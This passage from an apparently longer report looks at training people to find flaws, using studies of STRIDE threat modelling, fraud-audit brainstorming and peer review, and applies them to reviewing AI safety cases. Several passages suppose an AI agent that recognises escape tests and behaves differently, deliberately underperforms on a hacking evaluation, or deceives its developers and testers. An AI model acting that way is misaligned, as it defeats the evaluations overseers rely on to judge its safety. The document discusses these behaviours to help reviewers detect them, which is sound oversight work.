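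Precision was about 60% with both versions. Recall was 62% per element and 49% per interaction, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.028). But each team drew its own diagram, and the researchers made a separate answer key for each. The per-interaction teams tended to draw larger diagrams, so they may have had more threats to find.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the earlier experiment with 45 students, most of them working in pairs. It found no significant difference between the two STRIDE variants in precision or in real threats found per hour. It did not measure recall, so the one clear result of the earlier experiment remains untested.

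| Experiment | Teaching | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | Three lectures and a lab session | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | The same | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per element | Two lectures | about 60% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per interaction | Two lectures | about 60% | 49% |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | Videos and reading | 40% | not measured |
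| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | Videos and reading | 43% | not measured |

In the table, precision tends to be higher where students had more teaching, but the experiments also differed in the system, the size of the teams, the time allowed and the rules for marking. Any of these could explain the pattern. For example, Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as false if the students had left out its description. They marked 63 of one team's 70 threats as false, largely for this reason.

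The instructors also graded students only on taking part, because students who expect marks for each threat submit long lists full of false ones. A company that pays auditors or rewards staff by the number of objections they raise could likewise expect long lists full of false objections.

Long lists can mislead researchers as well. In an experiment with 63 students, described by Scandariato and colleagues, Opdahl and Sindre compared two other methods. The students seemed to find more threats with the method in which they drew a tree of the steps toward an attacker's goal, but nobody checked whether the threats were correct.

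The best evidence that STRIDE helps people find threats they would otherwise have missed comes from an informal comparison in the third year of the first experiment. Before using STRIDE, the four teams were asked to write rules for who could log in to the newspaper system and what each person could do in it. All four neglected the login rules, and none planned for an attacker who used a software fault to get round the restrictions. After the STRIDE analysis, the teams proposed hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and ways for the system to prove its identity to customers. Some also wanted to encrypt stored data in case an insider bypassed the controls.

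A course for reviewers should produce this kind of improvement. But the study had only four teams and no control group, so the improvement could also have come from spending more time on the same system. The researchers call for a proper experiment.

### Finding the threats that matter

A review that lists every threat can still be poor if the most serious one is far down the list. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Finding security threats that matter*, compared STRIDE with a version called eSTRIDE in case studies at two automotive companies. Analysts using STRIDE list threats and then rank them. With eSTRIDE, they first decide which assets are most important, then follow the data connected with those assets through the whole system.

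Both groups found the same number of threats in the available time, but the group using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. According to an earlier report on the research, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), the eSTRIDE group also worked out attacks in more detail and discussed whether each was feasible. The other group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

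A reviewer with a week to read a safety case of several hundred pages faces a similar choice. The results support starting from the worst outcomes in the top claim and tracing what would have to go wrong for each to happen. But the reviewer may rank something as unimportant because nobody has yet thought of the attack that makes it dangerous. For example, the password for an old test server may seem trivial if nobody has noticed that it also opens the main server.

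### Two hours of training in New York

Students have little reason to use STRIDE after the course ends. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught another threat modelling method to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems, then followed what they did with it (*The Battle for New York*, 2018). The 25 made up 37% of the organisation's workforce, and none had used threat modelling before.

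The method was Center of Gravity, which originated in 19th-century military strategy. Analysts state their objective and find the one asset that everything else depends on. They list what that asset does, what it needs to do so, and what would leave each need unmet. Then they consider who or what could cause this, and plan a defence. Trainees learned the method in a one-hour class, practising on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and on an invented online shop. Each then spent up to an hour with a researcher applying it to their own job.

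The 25 trainees proposed 147 defensive measures. By their own account, 33% were new to the organisation, 31% improved on existing defences, and 36% were already in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would deal with the threats they named, and correctly rejected a fake entry the researchers had added. The leaders thought only 16 of the plans had enough detail to carry out immediately. There was no answer key, so nobody knows what share of the city's real threats the trainees found.

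After 30 days, 20 of the 25 said they used ideas from the method in their daily work. After 120 days, the organisation had introduced changes in eight areas, and the researchers could measure the results of three:

- Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts.
- Staff installed 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring, and these revealed 541 attempted intrusions.
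- The city invited outside researchers to look for flaws in one of its web services for 24 hours, and they found three that were previously unknown.

Few training studies follow people back to their jobs or measure such practical results. These results show that the defences worked, but they don't show that the method taught people to anticipate threats. Multi-factor login was already standard advice. The trainee who recommended inviting outside researchers made a good decision, but it was those researchers who found the three flaws. There was also no control group, so any two hours set aside for thinking about weaknesses may have produced the same results if leaders were willing to act on the answers.

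Stevens and colleagues consider it an important finding that so many of the recommendations were simple. The organisation followed the required security standards but still lacked basic protections that its own staff could name within an hour. As in Klein's premortem on the military software, the people involved already had the relevant knowledge. An AI company might gain a good deal from giving its engineers the same two hours before looking for an outside reviewer with a rare talent.

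### Courses on thinking like an attacker

Some courses try to teach the mindset directly. In *Security Awareness Training Through Experiencing the Adversarial Mindset*, Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues (2023) had office workers in Denmark play a hacker attacking a fictional company. The participants used real hacking tools to break into an outdated application. There they found expired passwords and used the obvious pattern in them to guess a current one. The training took about an hour, and 34 people completed it.

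The participants rated their attitudes from 1 to 7 before and after. Their concern about security breaches rose from 5.4 to 5.9, and their intention to follow security rules from 6.1 to 6.4. Their estimate of the likelihood of a breach rose more, from 5.1 to 6.2. The researchers acknowledge that they had no control group. They also did not measure whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

The more serious limitation for a reviewer is that the instructions told participants which commands to run at every step, so they never had to find a weakness themselves. Experiencing an attack that someone else designed may be a good way to convince people that attacks are easy. Participants' higher estimate of the danger could also be wrong, like the lower confidence that follows a premortem, since nobody knew the true chance of a breach at their workplaces.

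*Entailing Security Mindset in Foundational CS Courses*, by Pournaghshband and Pournaghshband, describes a course in which beginners write simple banking software and their teacher then shows them how to attack it. For example, typing in an extremely long password may crash the program, and an attacker could use the same fault to take over the computer. The class discusses what went wrong before learning the usual remedy.

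The planned evaluation includes questionnaires with statements such as "I am confident I can learn to understand computer security concepts". Agreement would show that students had enjoyed the course or gained confidence. The evaluation also includes the tests that students write for their own programs, and these could be much more informative. If students who took the course tested for misuse the teacher never mentioned, and similar students who did not take it failed to do so, that would be evidence of a new habit.

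Students may already have some of the security mindset before they study security. Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, asked 15 computer science undergraduates to think aloud while they protected a simple adventure game against cheating. Only two had taken a security-related course. When a player pauses, the game saves their progress in a passcode, so anyone who works out how the passcodes are made can give themselves extra health or items. Some students realised that cheats might read the program to find this out.

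Jensen and colleagues found signs of a security mindset in these students but describe it as "often incomplete and inconsistent". They didn't score the flaws in the students' reasoning, so the study shows that beginners can think about attackers but not how well they do it. They had also told the students that players would try to cheat. A reviewer reading a polished safety case gets no such warning and may have to be suspicious without being prompted. A lab could prompt some of that suspicion by telling reviewers to assume that the system is trying to deceive its testers.

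### Experiments with AI assistance

The newest research is mostly about AI tools, which can produce lists of threats in seconds. In 2025 researchers were still testing fairly basic abilities. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reports that the best of five language models sorted threats to mobile phone networks into STRIDE's categories with 72% accuracy. For *Auspex* (2025), security experts rated the threats an AI assistant had suggested and mostly agreed that the assistant improved their work. Experts can recognise a false threat, but checking whether the listed threats are realistic does not show which threats are missing.

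*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) offers a better way of scoring. It compares Microsoft's threat modelling tool with one that uses a language model, and scores both against the weaknesses in two applications that programmers had deliberately made insecure. The answer key, unlike the one in the first STRIDE experiment, therefore doesn't depend on the method being tested. A teacher could use such applications to test people before and after a course. The weaknesses of well-known practice applications are often public, so a fair test would need new applications that neither the trainees nor their AI assistants had seen.

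*Beyond Automation* (2026) examines how language models change penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 people by experience and randomly split each pair between two conditions. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same environment, and the researchers scored the number and severity of the distinct weaknesses they found. A trial of a security course could use almost the same design, with the course in place of the AI tool.

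In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (February 2026), people used an AI assistant during a live hacking contest. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effectiveness and were less willing to use it in future contests. Better models have been released since the study.

None of these experiments tests whether people learn anything they can use without the tool, but the results do affect which skills are worth teaching. If a model can work through all 31 combinations in the agent example, it could correct the students' main weakness, and reviewers would spend their time deciding which threats are real and which are serious. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) sets out a plan to study that skill by having participants judge whether given threats are valid, with or without a diagram and with or without help from a language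 model. The researchers tried the design on 41 students and planned to repeat it with professionals.

### Training or self-selection

The courses leave open whether security professionals learn the mindset or choose the work because they already have it, which is the question behind Schneier's and Yudkowsky's doubts. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having one. From their accounts, the researchers divided it into three connected parts:

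- **Monitoring** is watching for anything that looks odd from a security point of view.
- **Investigating** is looking into an oddity until you know whether it reveals a flaw.
- **Evaluating** is judging how much the flaw matters in its wider context.

In the miniature safety case, monitoring would mean noticing that flagging harmful code does not by itself stop it. Investigating would mean asking the company who reads the flags and how quickly. If someone reads them every Monday, evaluating would mean working out whether harmful code could reach a product before the next reading.

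Schoenmakers and colleagues conclude that the three parts, monitoring, investigating and evaluating, develop in different ways. If so, some parts may be easier to teach than others. STRIDE gives people a routine for monitoring. Investigating depends more on technical knowledge, and evaluating depends more on knowing the organisation and what it stands to lose. A course could succeed at teaching one part and fail at the others, which is a good reason to score them separately.

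Interviews with people who have the mindset cannot show where it came from. The researchers did not interview people who took the same courses and never developed it, or people who had it and chose another career. Even if an interviewee accurately remembers always taking locks apart as a child, we don't know how many other children did the same and went into unrelated careers.

The other studies offer only hints. The Leuven students had all chosen an optional course and heard the same lectures, yet some teams found seven times the share of threats that others did. Talent could explain this, but so could effort, prior courses or one diligent teammate. In New York, neither education nor years of experience predicted how accurate a trainee's analysis was, but the researchers could hardly have detected a link with only 25 people, almost all of whom received good ratings. Tuma and colleagues found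 that security expertise had only a small effect on analysis quality at the two automotive companies. Together, these results give little support to the idea that only experienced security specialists can do useful threat modelling. They are weaker evidence about the rarer ability to find a threat that is not on any checklist.

Security researchers could separate the effects of talent and training, as the Good Judgment Project did in forecasting. They could have all participants analyse one system, give a randomly chosen half of them a course, and then have everyone analyse another system. If the people who scored best at the start also scored best at the end, and the trained half improved more overall, then talent and training would both matter. A company that needed reviewers would then do best to test applicants and train the ones it hired.

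Organisations that train reviewers would also have to keep them. The professionals in the interviews mostly spoke well of the mindset, but they also described strain on their mental health, tension at work and damage to personal relationships. People may therefore select themselves into the profession partly because they can tolerate the habit, and not only because they are good at it. The strain is a particular risk for reviewers on a lab's own staff, who have to keep looking for faults in the work of people they see every day. A manager who treats each objection as disloyalty could drive out the best reviewers, and then mistake the drop in objections for an improvement in the safety cases.

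## Financial auditors trained to look for fraud

Financial auditors have to find fault with a paying client who may be hiding something, much as reviewers on a lab's own staff have to find fault with colleagues. For more than twenty years, American rules have required audit teams to discuss how their client could be cheating, and researchers have tested these discussions and other ways of making auditors more alert. Auditors learn fairly readily to come up with better ideas about how a fraud could have happened, but it is harder to get them to change what they check.

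### Why the rules make auditors imagine fraud

Auditors look for material misstatements, which are errors or falsehoods large enough to matter to people who rely on a company's accounts. A misstatement is fraud if someone made it on purpose. The PCAOB regulates auditors of American listed companies, and its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, explains that intent matters because people who commit fraud hide it. They forge shipping documents, conceal side agreements with customers and back up each other's false explanations. Auditors rarely check whether documents are genuine, and they aren't trained to be experts at it. A method that is good at finding errors may therefore be useless against fraud. A random sample of 100 invoices will almost certainly expose a clerk who gets one in ten wrong, but it may not expose a manager who has forged perfect paperwork for every fake sale.

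The rule that audit teams must "brainstorm" about fraud took effect for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2002, according to the PCAOB. Under the current version, the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, senior team members discuss where the accounts are vulnerable, how managers could commit and conceal fraud, and which audit tests would address these risks. They also consider the fraud triangle, three conditions usually present when fraud occurs: pressure to commit it, an opportunity, and a way to justify it to oneself.

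The triangle also fits AI developers. A company that has promised investors a launch date is under pressure to call its model safe. If it alone decides which test results the reviewer sees, it has an opportunity to mislead, and its staff can rationalize a worrying result as a glitch. This can happen without a conspiracy. According to the fraud standard, managers may persuade themselves that a false figure is merely an aggressive reading of complicated rules.

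Auditors should bring professional scepticism to all of this, which the standard describes as "a questioning mind and a critical assessment" of the evidence. They should assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and should not accept weak evidence because past audits went well. During the brainstorming session, though, they have to set aside any belief that the managers are honest. Reviewers of safety cases could copy this combination of neutral judgement and one deliberately suspicious exercise, since a reviewer who stayed suspicious throughout would probably object to many sound steps.

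### Do teams have more ideas, or better ones?

Training could improve the number of fraud ideas auditors have, the quality of those ideas, and the tests auditors then choose. Carpenter (2007) studied the first two in *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment*. Working alone, auditors listed possible frauds and rated the risk, then did both again as a team. The teams had fewer ideas in total but more good ones than the auditors had alone, and some of the good ideas first came up in the discussion.

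The teams also rated the risk of fraud higher than their members had alone, especially when fraud was present. The discussion therefore seems to have done more than make everyone more suspicious. The experiments on premortems and confidence could not rule out such a general rise in suspicion. However, Carpenter's results cover only ideas and ratings, not the tests that the teams would have carried out.

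Other researchers disagree about whether people need to meet at all. *Internal Auditors' Fraud Judgments* compared lists made in group discussions with the pooled lists of people who worked alone. The groups named fewer fraud risks but more good ones, as in Carpenter's experiment. *Nominal versus Interacting Electronic Fraud Brainstorming in Hierarchical Audit Teams*, which tested 111 managers and seniors from two of the four largest accounting firms, found that people working separately had more and better ideas about how a fraud might have happened. The less experienced auditors in the interacting teams had left the work to others. Those teams communicated electronically, which may make this easier to do. Writing lists alone before the meeting, as in a premortem, could combine some of the benefits of working alone and in a group.

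How a team runs its discussion also matters. In 2009, Ken Trotman, Roger Simnett and Amna Khalifa compared audit teams that held an ordinary discussion, followed brainstorming rules or did a premortem. Teams using the brainstorming rules or the premortem came up with more and better ideas about potential frauds than teams holding an ordinary discussion. The experiment does not show whether the teams would have changed their audit tests. It is a good reason to give a meeting some structure, but a weaker reason to choose the premortem, since the brainstorming rules also helped. *A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures* (2010) reported on a far larger experiment, with 2,614 auditors, but its journal later retracted it, so its results should carry no weight.

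Auditors also have to discard wrong explanations. *Training Auditors to Perform Analytical Procedures Using Metacognitive Skills* (Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman, 2015) describes training that taught lower-level auditors to do this when a figure in the accounts looks odd. For example, a company may have recorded more sales than its factory could have supplied. It may have invented some of those sales, but it may also have sold old stock or bought goods from another manufacturer. The training covered "divergent" thinking, in which auditors come up with many explanations, and "convergent" thinking, in which they eliminate those that do not hold up.

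*Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills* reports that auditors who learned both parts of the training came up with better explanations than those who learned only the first. They were also more likely to think of the correct explanation and choose it. The study therefore measured whether auditors reached the right answer, as well as the number and quality of their ideas. It did not test whether they then planned a better audit.

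This training would be easy to adapt for AI reviewers. Suppose a model's success rate on a hacking test falls from 40% to 10% after an update. The model may have become less capable, it may be refusing to help, its tools may be broken, or it may have recognised the test and held back. A reviewer who stops at the first explanation will accept the developer's claim that the model is now safer. Listing all four lets a reviewer start eliminating them by reading the test records, where open refusals and error messages would be easy to see.

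### From a suspicion to a different test

Auditors can be right to suspect fraud and still respond badly. Emory Business' *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012) describes an experiment in which some auditors learned that a company had a serious weakness in its financial controls. They changed the audit plan more than auditors who did not know about the weakness, but mostly by taking larger samples throughout the audit, which cost more and was no better at uncovering fraud. Few of them designed a test for the specific fraud risk.

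The first two rows of this table use examples from the fraud standard, and the third applies the same idea to the miniature safety case.

| Suspicion | More of the usual test | A test aimed at the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse contains less stock than the company claims. | Count 200 boxes instead of 100. | Arrive unannounced, open boxes and look for hollow stacks. |
| Customers have secret agreements that let them return the goods. | Read more of the sales contracts. | Ask the customers about the terms. |
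| The AI agent recognised the escape runs as tests. | Run 4,000 tests instead of 400. | Make the test environment look like the agent's ordinary work, and check whether its behaviour changes. |

Increasing the number of clean runs from 400 to 4,000 lowers the highest escape rate compatible with the results from about 0.75% to 0.075%. But if the agent recognises every run as a test, the extra 3,600 runs provide almost no evidence about what it will do at work.

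The same problem appears in research from before the brainstorming rule. SAS 82, an auditing standard of the 1990s, required a separate assessment of fraud risk. Glover, Prawitt and colleagues (2003) found that auditors working under it were more sensitive to signs of fraud and more likely to increase the amount of testing, but found no evidence that they changed the kind of test. *Auditor identification of fraud risk factors and their impact on audit programs* examined real audits of 202 clients of three large firms and found that auditors had changed their procedures or staffing in only 20% of audits in the first year and 31% in the second. Some of the other clients may have given them no reason to change anything.

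Better risk ratings do not by themselves lead auditors to choose better tests. Mock, Srivastava and Wright (2017) gave 76 experienced auditors cases with and without specific fraud risks. Those who used a model based on the fraud triangle rated the high-risk cases as high and the low-risk cases as low, while those who used the traditional model gave both about the same rating. In forecasting terms, the fraud triangle model improved resolution. Yet the auditors who used it did not choose more effective tests. The researchers suggest that they may have lacked the necessary experience and training in fraud.

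### Thinking about what the fraudster expects

One technique did lead to better tests. In strategic reasoning, auditors consider how the client may be concealing a fraud from them in particular. Researchers at the University of Alabama distinguish several levels of it. Suppose that a company has 40 warehouses, and its auditors visit the ten largest every December:

- At level zero, the auditors follow the standard procedure and count the stock in the ten largest.
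- At level one, they ask how a manager could fake the stock, and they open some of the boxes.
- At level two, they realise that the manager expects them at the ten largest warehouses and would put the fake stock somewhere else. They visit a small one without warning.

*Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures* (Hoffman and Zimbelman, 2009) tested strategic reasoning and group brainstorming on practising audit managers. The managers planned an audit for a case with a high risk of fraud, using one method, both or neither. A panel of fraud experts had already identified which changes to the standard plan would be effective for that case, so the researchers could compare the managers' plans with theirs.

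Strategic reasoning and brainstorming each led to more effective changes to the audit plan, and using both was not significantly better than using one. *How Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Can Help Auditors Detect Fraud* (2012), by the same researchers, reports that once a manager had reasoned strategically alone, bringing other managers into the discussion did not improve the plan. This is encouraging for a small team of AI reviewers, because a prompt takes much less time than a meeting. But the researchers measured the quality of the plan, not the number or quality of fraud ideas, and nobody carried out the plans to see whether they would find the fraud. The managers also worked only on a high-risk case, so the experiment does not show whether strategic reasoning would have led them to waste time on an honest client.

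Strategic reasoning also shows a weakness in checking the riskiest-looking areas first. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* points out that managers can respond by falsifying the accounts that auditors regard as low-risk. The same objection applies to eSTRIDE, the threat modelling method that starts from the most important assets. A reviewer who uses it could spend some time on randomly chosen parts of the safety case, where a developer with something to hide would not expect much scrutiny.

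Two other experiments suggest that auditors' response to fraud risk can improve. Popova (2018) asked auditors to assess the risk of error and the risk of fraud separately, instead of in the traditional categories. Their sensitivity to risk was about the same, but when the risk of fraud was high, they added more new procedures and assigned more experienced staff. Austin and Carpenter added game-like elements to the reminders about fraud that firms send auditors. Auditors who got these reminders were more aware of the important ideas and acted more effectively to detect fraud, while those who got the usual reminders did not respond when the risk increased. Many companies' annual safety training is probably similar to the usual reminders.

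Auditors still have to suspect the right risks. In his dissertation experiment, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification*, Simon (2008) found that auditors who named relevant fraud risks went on to choose relevant procedures, while those who named irrelevant risks chose irrelevant ones. Each imaginary threat may therefore lead to a test that wastes time.

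### Workload, clients and the cost of false alarms

Even an auditor who knows the right test may have reasons not to run it. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists client pressure for tight deadlines and lower fees, shortages of staff and time within the firm, and the desire for good client satisfaction ratings. The way firms evaluate their staff may also unintentionally discourage scepticism.

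An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 audits involve a material fraud, and that an extra test catches 16 of the 20 but also raises a false alarm at 10% of the 980 honest companies. Of the 114 alarms, 98 are false, so about six times out of seven the auditor has upset the client and gone over budget without finding a fraud. The test may still be worth running, because an undetected fraud can cost investors far more than 98 wasted investigations. But the auditor's manager sees the wasted hours every year and may never see a fraud. In experiments published in 2016, Joseph Brazel and colleagues found that evaluators penalised auditors who had been appropriately sceptical but had found no misstatement.

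AI reviewers could face the same problem, and a delayed launch may cost a company much more than a late audit. A lab that wants honest objections should judge reviewers by whether their doubts were reasonable given the evidence at the time, not by whether those doubts turned out to be right. It still has to count false alarms, or it won't be able to notice a reviewer who objects to everything.

Auditors who feel more secure seem to perform better. The University of Georgia's *Empowered auditors make for more efficient audits* reports that auditors who felt more empowered asked more questions and were much better at detecting fraud, even when short of time. This may be partly because good auditors feel more confident. In *Audit plans and fraud risk*, auditors who imagined advising someone else revised the plan to match expert recommendations more closely than those making the decision themselves.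 When the decision-makers did follow the experts' plan, it was partly because they believed the regulator wanted it. A reviewer who is reluctant to ask for an expensive test could try asking what they would tell a colleague to do.

Pressure also affects the brainstorming sessions. Landis, Jerris and Braswell report that in 2007 the PCAOB found that some teams had held the session late, left out key members or skipped it. A session held after most of the testing is unlikely to change the tests. Landis and his co-authors describe a better practice at one international firm, where the team rates each possible risk as high, medium or low and then writes specific procedures to deal with it.

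The quality of brainstorming sessions varies a great deal. *Auditors' Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud* surveyed auditors about their sessions in 179 real audits. It identified 21 good practices, and teams tended to work well when they used at least ten, according to strategy+business. Teams with better sessions also used methods such as surprise inventory checks, co-author Joe Brazel told NC State (2010). Many experiments failed to produce changes in testing of this sort. However, the survey relied on auditors' own descriptions, and a conscientious team might hold a good session and choose good tests without one causing the other.

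### Training sceptics or hiring them

In an experiment by Brasel, Hatfield and colleagues (2019), auditors became more sceptical in their judgements when they reassessed the fraud risk during the audit, or when they questioned the client's operational staff before starting their tests. But only those who were sceptical by nature became more inclined to act on their doubts. A course might therefore make most reviewers more sceptical but change how only a few of them act.

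A panel may not need many natural sceptics. *Fraud Brainstorming Group Composition* found that groups with a minority of sceptics rated the risk of fraud higher than groups with none, partly because they considered more ideas. The other members kept their higher ratings afterwards and tended to regard the sceptic as the group's best member. Groups with a majority of sceptics did not give higher ratings than groups with none. The higher ratings alone do not show that the mixed groups were more accurate.

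Enget (2015), in *Indicators of Fraud Detection Proficiency and Their Impact on Auditor Judgments*, found that experience of fraud work improved the changes auditors made to their audit plans, while auditors with a fraud certificate were more likely to do unnecessary testing. Brundage and colleagues have called for certificates for AI auditors. Anyone designing these should check that holders are better at choosing tests, not just more willing to ask for them.

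### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Financial auditors know a lot about how companies cheat. Because fraudulent accounts often overstate revenue, the 2002 rules required auditors to presume that revenue was a fraud risk at every client. The fraud standard also lists ways of hiding missing stock. AI reviewers have few confirmed failures to base such a list on, and AI systems change quickly enough that an old list could mislead them. Accountants also have long-established rules about what a correct set of accounts looks like, whereas AI developers and reviewers are still working out what a good safety case should contain.

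Hoffman and Zimbelman could score audit plans because fraud experts knew which tests would work in the case they used. A panel of AI experts could write a similar answer key for a safety case, but they would have to rely more on their own opinions about dangers that have never occurred. A course that brought reviewers' judgments closer to the panel's might only teach them to share the experts' blind spots.

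Most auditors never come across a material fraud in their careers, according to Beasley and Jenkins, so they get little more feedback from experience than an AI reviewer does. They do have the advantage of old cases to practise on. Stuart found that inexperienced student auditors made more accurate judgements when given explanatory feedback than those who had the same training and practice without it. Even so, the profession has not solved the problem of teaching auditors to detect fraud. The Center for Audit Quality's *Assessing and Responding to Fraud Risk* (2024) still urged firms to train all their auditors in fraud and to bring in specialists where needed, and Abidoye (2025) describes a continuing gap in British auditors' skills.

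An AI reviewer may also have to consider deception by the model as well as by the developer, because a model can mislead its own developer. The fraud triangle and questions to staff are little help if everyone at the company believes the test results. Strategic reasoning is more promising, since a reviewer can ask which tests the model could predict and how it would behave to pass them. But revealing too much of this reasoning is risky. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes research in which managers committed less fraud when they knew that auditors were reasoning strategically, but the remaining fraud was harder to detect.

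## Journal and software reviewers tested on planted errors

Most of the audit experiments stopped at the audit plan. Researchers have tested reviewers for medical journals and software projects more directly, by counting how many known errors they find in a document. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports the closest thing so far to a trial of whether people can learn to find flaws in other people's arguments. Trained reviewers found about one more of the nine major errors than untrained reviewers did.

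### A day of training at the BMJ

The researchers randomly assigned about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package sent by post, or no training. The workshop and the package both taught what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial (a study that assigns people to treatments by chance).

The test used three published reports of randomised trials, which were disguised and given nine major and five minor errors each. The reviewers assessed one paper before the training, a second paper two or three months after it, and the third about six months later. They knew that the papers were part of a study. Two researchers counted the errors each reviewer found, without knowing which group the reviewer belonged to.

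Before the training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, with little difference between the groups. These are the results afterwards:

| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

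On the second paper, the package raised the share of major errors found from 24% to 35%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. On the third paper, the difference was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how well people did at the start.

The gap between the trained and untrained reviewers shrank because the untrained group improved more. The trained reviewers also found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, which suggests they had not forgotten what they learned. The untrained reviewers may have learned from practising on two test papers, or the third paper may have contained errors that were easier to spot without training. Weaker reviewers were also more likely to drop out. Those who stopped after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

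About four in five people in each trained group thought their reviews would improve. But on the second paper, editors rating the reviews from 1 to 5 scored the package group only 0.29 points higher than the untrained group, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. The day-long workshop did no better than the package.

The effect on verdicts lasted longest. On the third paper, 91% of the package group still recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right answer for all three papers, so this looks like better judgement. But the researchers included no sound paper and did not report how many false objections people raised, so part of the effect may have been greater caution, as with the bias-training game.

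### Which errors reviewers missed

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) found that reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, in which people are not assigned to groups truly at random. Reviewers were especially poor at noticing errors about the context of the study. Randomisation is a standard topic in courses on medical research, whereas checking the context requires knowledge from outside the paper. Reviewers of a safety case might similarly notice that there were few test runs more easily than they notice that the tests differ from the agent's real work, though nobody has measured this.

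Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a scientist who had unknowingly taken part in another of the *BMJ*'s planted-error tests described listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editor wanted them. Stopping at three is sensible when a paper is hopeless, but it is a bad way to review a safety case because the developer will probably fix those flaws and resubmit it with the others still there.

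Stopping early can't be the main explanation for the low scores, though. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no reason to stop after a few fatal flaws, yet they found fewer errors than reviewers who recommended it. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation in any of the papers, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection. The reviews that approve a system matter most to a regulator, and in this trial the favourable reviews were the least thorough.

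Individual reviewers also differed widely. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the standard deviation in errors found on the first paper was 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good, luck would have produced at most about 1.4. This is another reason for a lab to test applicants before choosing reviewers.

### Would a longer course work better?

Schroter and colleagues suggested that reviewers might need something between a one-day workshop and a year of postgraduate study. They cited earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. But formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict higher ratings from editors in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007), which compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with the ratings of their 2,856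 reviews.

Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, tested mentoring as another way to extend the teaching. They randomly assigned new reviewers for an emergency medicine journal to receive written guidance alone or to discuss their first three reviews with a good senior reviewer as well. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combines four randomised trials of training, feedback and mentoring at this journal and the *BMJ*. On average, the interventions had no effect on the quality of reviews, but the results varied considerably between trials. The trials measured quality by editors' ratings, which had changed little in the *BMJ* trial even though the number of errors found rose by almost half.

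A newer course in Berlin, described in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (2026), lasts about 18 weeks. It includes 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops, in which doctoral students review manuscripts that the *BMJ* is considering. The researchers compared editors' ratings of the students' reviews before and after the course. The study had neither a control group nor planted errors, so it is weak evidence on whether the course helps people find flaws.

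### What several reviewers find together

If one reviewer finds a third of the flaws, the obvious remedy is to use more than one. Suppose each reviewer has a probability p of finding any given flaw, and one reviewer's misses tell you nothing about another's. Then n reviewers working separately will find this share between them:

share found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently has a 1/3 chance of finding a flaw, the chance that three reviewers all miss it is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%. Together, three reviewers would therefore find about 70% of flaws, and six would find about 91%.

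In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. For example, a safety case might have nine flaws, where 80% of reviewers find each of the three easiest, 15% find each of the next three, and 5% find each of the three hardest. The average reviewer still finds a third of the flaws, but adding reviewers helps much less than it would if all nine were equally hard to find. In the worst case, every reviewer finds the same three flaws, and adding more reviewers never uncovers the other six.

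| Number of reviewers | Misses independent | Some flaws much harder than others | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 70% | 51% | 33% |
| 6 | 91% | 63% | 33% |

In the middle column, the six reviewers almost always find the easy flaws, but there is still about a 74% chance that none of them will find a given obscure flaw. Hiring six people with the same background could make this worse, since a flaw that is obscure to one would probably be obscure to the rest.

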